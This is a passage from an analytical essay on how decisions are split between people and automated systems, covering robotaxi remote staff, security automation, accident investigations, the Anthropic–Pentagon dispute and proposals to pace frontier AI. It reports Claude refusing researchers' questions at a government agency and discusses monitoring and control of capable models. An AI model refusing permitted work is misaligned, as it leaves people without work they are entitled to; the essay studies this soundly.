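Waymo, the largest American operator, said in its letter that its remote staff do not watch particular cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual obstruction, it sends a question to a pool of workers, and whoever is free and qualified replies with information or a suggested path. Replies take seconds on average. The car keeps driving while it waits and usually resolves the question before anyone replies. It can also reject the advice.

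This arrangement is nearly the reverse of Claude Code's, where the person watches and decides when to step in. Here the car determines when to ask a person for help, and someone who isn't asked won't notice a mistake. This avoids the boredom that made Norman Mackworth's volunteers miss signals, but it relies on the car detecting when it needs help.

| Company | What remote staff may do | What the vehicle does without them |
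|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |
| May Mobility | Suggest choices, or approve ones outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Moves to a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, and as a last resort drive at up to 10 mph | Not stated |
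| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Pulls over |

Unlike the other companies, Tesla lets staff drive, but only from a standstill or below 2 mph, when nothing else has worked. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training. Aurora (2026) wrote that a truck's safety should not depend on anyone answering.

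About 70 Waymo remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026), or one for every 43 cars. Each person covers fewer active cars when some are parked. Waymo also provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for a question.

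That ceiling doesn't show how often cars send requests. If each request took 30 seconds, the staff could handle up to three or four per ride, but they may handle far fewer. All seven companies declined to tell Markey the rate, and several called it a trade secret. Waymo said that the rate was not material to judging its software and that requests per mile had fallen over time. Both claims may be true, but outsiders can't check them without the rate.

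*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the account of the replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises the companies for deciding for themselves how much signal delay is safe. Typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard covers them. The office cites research that found 300 milliseconds dangerous, but that research concerned driving a car remotely. Delay matters less for advice that a car can ignore, and understanding the scene takes a worker much longer than the signal delay.

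The more serious objection is that the car may follow bad advice. According to the office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The car's ability to reject advice protects passengers when its own sensors reveal the danger, but it has less basis for rejecting a wrong answer when it asked for help because it didn't understand what it saw.

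Waymo also plans its shifts from a forecast, based on requests by city and time of day, so a surge like the one during San Francisco's power failure can leave it short-staffed. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if the staff can't keep up. This is a useful precaution, and few operators of coding agents do anything like it.

### Computer security

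The shortest times in any of these fields come from computer security. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) argues that a person who has to notice an alert, evaluate it and withdraw access can't stop an intruder who gets from the first computer to another on the same network in 27 seconds. The figure for this interval, called *breakout time*, comes from the 2026 Global Threat Report of CrowdStrike, a security company.

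The fastest case CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds, but its average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes. The argument for leaving people out therefore holds in the extreme case but is much weaker in the ordinary one, where an analyst who sees the alert promptly has time to act. An analyst with a half-hour queue will be too late even in the average case.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also cite a figure from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, of 22 seconds between one group breaking in and handing the access to another. This measures how soon a second and perhaps more dangerous group can arrive, but not how long that group takes to do harm. Both companies sell protection against fast attacks, so they have a reason to put the shortest times in the headline.

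Security firms have already moved some responses into the fast layer. Microsoft's Defender software, for example, can automatically cut a computer off from the network or disable a user's account when it detects an attack with high confidence, and staff can reverse either step. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that an accountable person authorise these actions in advance.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi want to extend this to the AI tools that companies use themselves. Their proposed system, which they have not built, would permit, modify or block each interaction within a tenth of a second and pass only ambiguous cases to people. The surveys they collect suggest that many companies lack basic monitoring. In one, organisations reported 82 percent confidence in how they governed their AI agents but actively monitored only 47 percent of them.

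### Target selection in the Iran campaign

American forces reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. He added that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

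A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this average does not measure the time spent on each, because planners choose many targets long before a war and many people can review them in parallel. Neither statement gives the number of reviewers, the minutes each spent per target, or how often they rejected a recommendation, all of which are needed to know how much judgement the pace allowed.

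Even the rejection rate would be hard to interpret, for the same reason as Claude Code's 93 percent, unless someone planted known errors among the recommendations in an exercise. Cooper's description also leaves it unclear what the tools did in those seconds. Sorting satellite images faster would give an officer more time to think, but producing more targets per officer would leave the officer less time for that.

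### Who moved the boundary

In coding and driving, machines now make more of the decisions that people used to make. Anthropic employees intervened 5.4 times per session with their coding agent in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent in 2026, because the cars had learned to change lanes around them.

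The robotaxi companies deliberately transferred decisions from people to cars, through engineering work that they tested before release. A car that can pass a parked lorry no longer needs to request human help with one. Motional can say which decisions it transferred and roughly when, though the public learned of this only because a senator asked.

Thousands of people using coding agents each decide how much the agent may do alone, usually by changing a setting in the middle of a job. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1 percent. If developers set autonomy according to risk, it would vary much more between activities such as documentation and security. Even developers working on safety-critical systems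 reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varies with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users also approve things when they are tired. The warning applies to AULA's plan to learn from past approvals.

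Employers could decide for all their staff which decisions go to machines, but some appear to be giving up that power. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi report that the share of organisations requiring IT approval before anyone deploys an AI tool fell from 45 to 38 percent in a year. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20 percent of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did. The rest would struggle to work out which decisions they had handed over, or when.

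## Accidents where the layers failed each other

Few developers keep logs of which decisions they handed to an agent. But aircraft carry recorders and exchanges time-stamp every order, so after a serious accident investigators can often work out, to the second, who or what was in control. Their reports show how handoffs between layers fail, which averages from ordinary use do not.

### Opposite orders over Lake Constance

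On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. TCAS first warns a crew of traffic. If the gap keeps closing, the two units coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

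The German air accident investigator reconstructed the last two minutes in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A warning system in Karlsruhe alerts a German controller, who tries to phone Zurich and can't get through |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
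| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb, and the commander replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction and places the other aircraft on the wrong side |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, and the controller doesn't notice the message |
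| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet when it hit the Boeing. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed that far beneath it, and if the Tupolev had climbed, TCAS would have separated them. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

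The Karlsruhe controller saw the danger 128 seconds before the collision but could not warn Zurich by phone, because maintenance had cut off Zurich's main telephone system and the backup had a fault. The same work had disabled the visual conflict alert on the Zurich controller's screen, and the screen did not show that it was off. He was alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations on two radio frequencies, and after he saw the Tupolev descend, he turned back to a delayed Airbus.

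The Tupolev crew's operations manual also supported their choice, since it gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, this ambiguity had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret the procedure differently.

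Three months after the accident, BFU asked ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, to require pilots to follow a TCAS order whatever a controller says before, during or after it, unless doing so is too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots must never manoeuvre opposite to the order. ICAO now gives TCAS this priority, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot's website. The rule makes sense even if controllers usually have better judgement, because TCAS coordinates both aircraft and the controller may not know which orders the pilots have received. BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send TCAS orders to controllers automatically.

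Crews can still hesitate under the new rule. On 10 June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew first followed TCAS, then went back to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

### A minute to decide in Kuwait

Less than nine months after Überlingen, American soldiers in Kuwait trusted a machine they should have doubted. Just before midnight UTC on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence published the British investigation's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

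The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the soldiers believed it was attacking them. They sent the standard electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no answer, and fired. The rules of engagement allowed this as self-defence.

The crew had about one minute to decide, twelve times the minimum ARI proposes and far more than the ten seconds in ARI's account of the case.

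The soldiers had nothing to check the machine against. The Tornado's encrypted transponder was silent, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The ministry describes the battery as "operating autonomously" because it lacked these links, but the soldiers themselves launched the missile.

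The crew's training made a second look less likely. The ministry writes that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If this crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous when the target is a real anti-radiation missile, and a crew can't know in advance whether it is. The investigators listed the training and firing doctrine as contributory factors, along with the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. People had set those criteria, as part of the operating envelope, before the night of the accident.

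The two accidents also show why no general rule about trusting machines would have worked. A pilot who obeys a false TCAS order usually changes altitude unnecessarily and then returns, while soldiers who obey a false missile warning may kill their own side. Even if the two machines were wrong equally often, giving the machine priority would be much safer in the cockpit than at the missile battery.

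The recommendations in the ministry's summary mostly concern aircraft and planning. A control authority should check every aircraft's transponder after take-off, the Tornado's cockpit should warn of every kind of transponder failure, and airspace planners should work more closely with airspace users. On Patriot training and doctrine, the British could do little beyond sharing their report and having liaison officers follow up on American action.

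FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the ministry attributed the accident to "unique circumstances". On 2 April, less than two weeks after the accident, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). A second case in the same war suggests that at least some of the causes were not unique.

### A halt of five seconds and 45 minutes without one

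On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. The two responsible regulators, the SEC and the CFTC (which oversees futures markets), reconstructed the event in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Their account begins at 2:32 p.m., when an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion.

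The firm had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This created a feedback loop, because fast trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. Between 2:30 and 3:00, volume in the E-mini was ten times its average, according to the Futures Industry Association's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*. The price fell by more than 5 percent in the four and a half minutes ending at 2:45:27.

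At 2:45:28 an automatic pause on the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to prevent a price fall from triggering a chain of automatic sales. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match them. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the original program kept selling for several more minutes.

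A person can barely read a headline in five seconds, so the halt mainly gave trading programs and the people already watching a chance to place new orders before the next sale. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that the number of orders waiting to trade stayed much lower than before.

The halt coincided with the day's lowest price, but one event can't show that the price would have kept falling without it. Economists also still disagree about how much of the fall the single seller caused. Better evidence for the pause comes from individual shares, which kept trading because the halt covered only the futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. The SEC Historical Society quotes the regulators' conclusion that "the automated execution of a large sell order can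 trigger extreme price movements". Automatic pauses for individual shares followed.

Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital had a similar runaway process and no automatic stop. The SEC describes the case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight's technicians installed new software on the servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once activated the old program. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades, and nobody had tested whether the old program would still stop when it should.

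On 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails about an error between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. Staff didn't normally read those messages, because Knight had not designed them as alarms. After the opening, the eighth server responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of orders to the market. Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes and ended up with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million.

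Senior staff were watching almost from the start as positions piled up in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. If the positions grew evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within the first second. Knight already had automatic stops for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

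Without such a stop, and with no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program on those as well. The British nuclear regulator's half-hour rule is based on the assumption that people make this kind of mistake early in an emergency. The futures exchange's halt, by contrast, worked without anybody knowing why the price was falling.

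The SEC's rule requiring brokers to block erroneous orders automatically was already in force, so the reform was largely to enforce it. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under that rule, according to the SEC (2013), and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC also criticised Knight's handling of earlier incidents. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly trading on test data, and it fixed that fault without asking what other systems could send bad orders.

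### Robotaxis that all asked at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. That day the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over.

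This account comes from the company, which did not give the number of requests or the length of the waits but did say that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. If every crossing had required a 30-second answer, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, or 50 minutes for each of the roughly 70 remote staff Waymo later reported having on duty worldwide. That would have been manageable if spread over a day, so the trouble probably came from requests arriving in bursts or from answers that took much longer than usual. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Saturation* (2025) treats the backlog as a case of saturation, in which demand exceeds what a system can handle.

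The safe default of waiting made the overload worse. A single car waiting at a junction inconveniences a few people, but many cars waiting at once block one another and the streets that fire engines need. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, staff may then have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car as a separate problem. A car's request also competes for staff with the requests of the cars stuck behind it.

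Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Its main remedy is to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This moves the decision from remote staff to the fast layer, the cars themselves, which had already handled most of these crossings. Waymo also promised better emergency plans and more work with the city.

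The new information will help in the next power cut, but less in an emergency that confuses the cars in some other way. Knight's narrow repairs show the risk of fixing only the last fault. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a news story carried by LexisNexis that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. A test of this would have to cover how the remote staff handle most of the fleet asking for help at once, and what the cars do when nobody answers.

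### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people. Most of the collapse happened too quickly for anyone to intervene, so any human intervention would have had to come earlier. The frequency reserves that steady the continental grid on ordinary days were little help, because the problem was voltage. Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place, and operators control it mainly through *reactive power*, the part of the current that sustains electric and magnetic fields without delivering energy. Generators and other equipment can absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby.

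POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) sets out the sequence from the final report of an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power flows swing back and forth, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing develops between distant parts of the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points, and large renewable plants begin cutting output by about 500 megawatts |
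| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems start disconnecting customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

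Many of the renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. The higher voltage caused other plants to disconnect, which protected their own equipment but removed still more absorption, until the system collapsed. A significant number disconnected before the voltage reached the threshold specified for their grid connection, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026).

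By 12:33:18 the grid had lost a little over 2,500 megawatts, less than the 3,000 that Europe's containment reserve can cover. The emergency systems worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of power, and the problem was high voltage. The reserve replaces missing energy and does not lower voltage. Disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to push voltage up further.

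Operators had a chance to act between 12:22, when the second swing ended, and 12:32. They could have connected more equipment that absorbs reactive power, but staff had to switch much of it by hand. They could also have asked power stations to absorb more, but several conventional stations supplied less than 75 percent of the reactive power that the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, requested at critical moments, and control room staff couldn't see the shortfall as it happened.

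Operators in Spain and France had also used up some of the margin earlier, when they reduced exports and reconnected lines to calm the swings. This worked, but it raised the voltage. By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, the top of the range that the panel wants all of Europe to adopt, so the main reading gave little reason for alarm. Connecting more equipment at 12:25 might have prevented the collapse, though that is much easier to see now. Once the voltage began to rise, operators had 79 seconds before Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

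The larger mistakes were made over months or years. Regulators had allowed plants to run with a fixed ratio of reactive power to output, and operators had relied on hand-switched equipment as the grid's behaviour grew more variable. Who should have corrected this is disputed. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that Marina Serrano, president of Aelec, which represents Spain's large electricity companies, blames Red Eléctrica for running that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation despite earlier warnings about voltage. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica denies wrongdoing. Neither is neutral, since Aelec's members own many of the conventional power stations and Red Eléctrica had a representative on the panel.

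According to ENTSO-E, the panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and rapid generator disconnections. It could not explain some of the disconnections because several plant owners said they had no fault records. Its 22 recommendations include a live view of reactive power, a review of protection settings, and better data for future investigations.

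Spain has begun to move voltage control into the fast layer by letting renewable plants adjust voltage actively. By the end of October 2026, eighteen months after the blackout, Red Eléctrica had approved about 15 gigawatts for this service, less than half of the 32.5 that could provide it (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*). It had approved five of those 15 in the previous three months.

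Restoring power after a collapse depends far more on people than preventing one does. Parts of Spain waited 16 hours for power. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator, the CNMC, has since criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination, called on it to exercise more control over the power stations that restart the grid, and warned that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process. *The Iberian Outage* (T&D World, 2026) reports that the panel also wants regular tests of power stations' ability to start without outside electricity.

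### Why accident files cannot give a rate

Designers can use an investigation's account of how a failure happened, even if it happened only once. But to decide which layer should have authority, they also need to know how often each layer goes wrong, which accident files don't record. Suppose that one crew had disobeyed in half of all collisions that follow a TCAS order. The danger of disobeying would still depend on how often crews disobey. Disobeying would be about 99 times as dangerous as obeying if crews disobey one order in a hundred, but no more dangerous if they disobey half of all orders.

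The fast layer's successes are especially hard to count because hardly anyone investigates them. Grid reserves correct small deviations all day, and nobody opens an inquiry. The five-second halt of 2010 is well documented only because it happened during a crash, and the figure of 7,000 dark signals became public because Waymo was defending its record. People's successes are easy to miss too, since a Patriot crew that doubted a false alarm and held its fire would have left no wreckage to examine. Anyone who judged the layers by accidents alone would tend to ignore these successes and take authority from whichever layer had failed most recently.

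Aviation comes closest to solving this, because investigators there also examine near misses such as the one at Bern. BFU's proposal to send TCAS orders to the ground automatically would also help. It was meant to keep controllers informed, but an authority that kept the messages could use them to count how often crews obey the orders and study what happens when they don't.

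## Who sets the boundary

Better records of near misses would help people estimate how often each layer goes wrong. But someone still has to decide how many errors are too many, and needs the authority to act on that decision. At least seven kinds of decision-maker hold some of that authority.

| Who draws the line | What they know best | Whom they answer to | How soon they can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
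| Legislators | What voters will accept | Voters | Months to years |
| Regulators | An industry's record, where companies must report it | Governments and courts | Months to years |
| Military commanders | The mission and the threat | Senior officers and, above them, elected leaders | Minutes to hours, within standing orders |
| Developers | How a model fails in tests | Owners and customers | Days for new terms, months for a new model |
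| Deploying firms | Their own operations | Owners, customers and courts | The same day |
| Users | The task in front of them | An employer, or nobody | Seconds |
| The machine, when it chooses what to escalate | The details of the current step | Nobody directly, though its developer and deployer may be liable | Every action |

People who can change the boundary quickly tend to answer to few others. A programmer can hand a class of decisions to a coding agent by changing a setting, while a legislator has to persuade a majority first. Many programmers seem to make that change without much thought about risk. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree.

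One way to combine the candidates is to let a faster party narrow the limits that a slower one has set, but never widen them. A user could then demand more approvals than the employer requires, and a company could forbid uses that the law allows. AULA applies this rule to the model that learns from a person's past decisions. The rule makes sense when doing too little is safer than doing too much, which is often not the case in a war. The most prominent boundary dispute of 2026 began when a developer refused military uses that its customer considered lawful.

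### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The terms for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

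Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objected to fully autonomous weapons and to surveillance for different kinds of reasons. He wrote that the weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but that today's models are not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Department on reliability, but it had not accepted. His objection to surveillance concerned values and a gap in the law. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Testing could one day overturn the objection to weapons, but not the objection to surveillance, which does not depend on the model making mistakes.

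Amodei accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, thought the restrictions contradicted this and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call the company "in real time" for any exception. The America First Policy Institute makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

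If Michael's account is right, the exception procedure was badly designed. A commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, and the two sides should have agreed on the exceptions in advance. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

Anthropic also could not have enforced its limits by itself, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The limits existed only in the contract. DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman replied that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for surveillance. That part of the dispute was therefore more about who could prohibit surveillance than about a planned use.

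On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

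### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. The first defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. She noted that Michael had emailed the company the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

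On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation, even without a bad motive. The judges cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they also relied on the company's power to train the model and, in theory, to send altered updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this statute required malice too.

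Part of the majority's concern would apply to any supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. A supplier that accepts every lawful use can still deliver a model that refuses an order or misreads one. The evidence specific to Anthropic was weaker. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the refusals. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

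On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the second designation stands unless the company prevails. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

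Both courts ruled on what a government may do to a supplier that thinks Claude isn't reliable enough to select targets, but neither decided whether it is. The appeals court also gave a reason why judges are unlikely to set the boundary themselves. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the danger of judges managing "how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its final ruling came 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition, whereas Hegseth had changed the rules in an afternoon.

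A developer's limits also apply only to its own product. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Under "all lawful uses," whoever makes the law sets the boundary. The Pentagon largely writes its own rules on autonomous weapons, so for these weapons the phrase mostly means whatever the Pentagon currently permits itself to do. A statute such as ARI's five-second minimum would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers, and elected legislators would have to defend it.

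### Firms that slow themselves down

On 30 November 2026 two rival companies proposed limits on themselves, whereas in the Pentagon dispute a company had tried to limit a customer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The reasoning is that people might lose control of a system that far exceeded their understanding, even if it was designed to follow their intentions. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The main test for the first threshold would be whether the developer can reliably monitor the model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

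OpenAI suggests *perplexity* as part of the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of pieces of text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. At one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. Lower is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

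Companies can compare the figure only if they test on the same text. It also measures little of what a model can do with a web browser or a laboratory, so OpenAI has good reason to plan to combine it with other evaluations.

On the same day, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, adds that the company will extend the delay if safety progress is not good enough by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using each new model to improve its successors.

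Amodei wants a law to go further. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next frontier models, with an exception for safety work. A qualified public agency could lengthen the wait and would set the capability thresholds beyond which companies could not train or deploy a model without better safeguards. Amodei suggests no figures for these thresholds.

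The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, an assumption he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days.

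Either wait is long enough only if outsiders can evaluate a model in that time, and neither figure was based on how long that takes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reported. If that continues, each year evaluators will have to assess more change in the same 14 days, which strengthens the case for letting an agency extend the wait.

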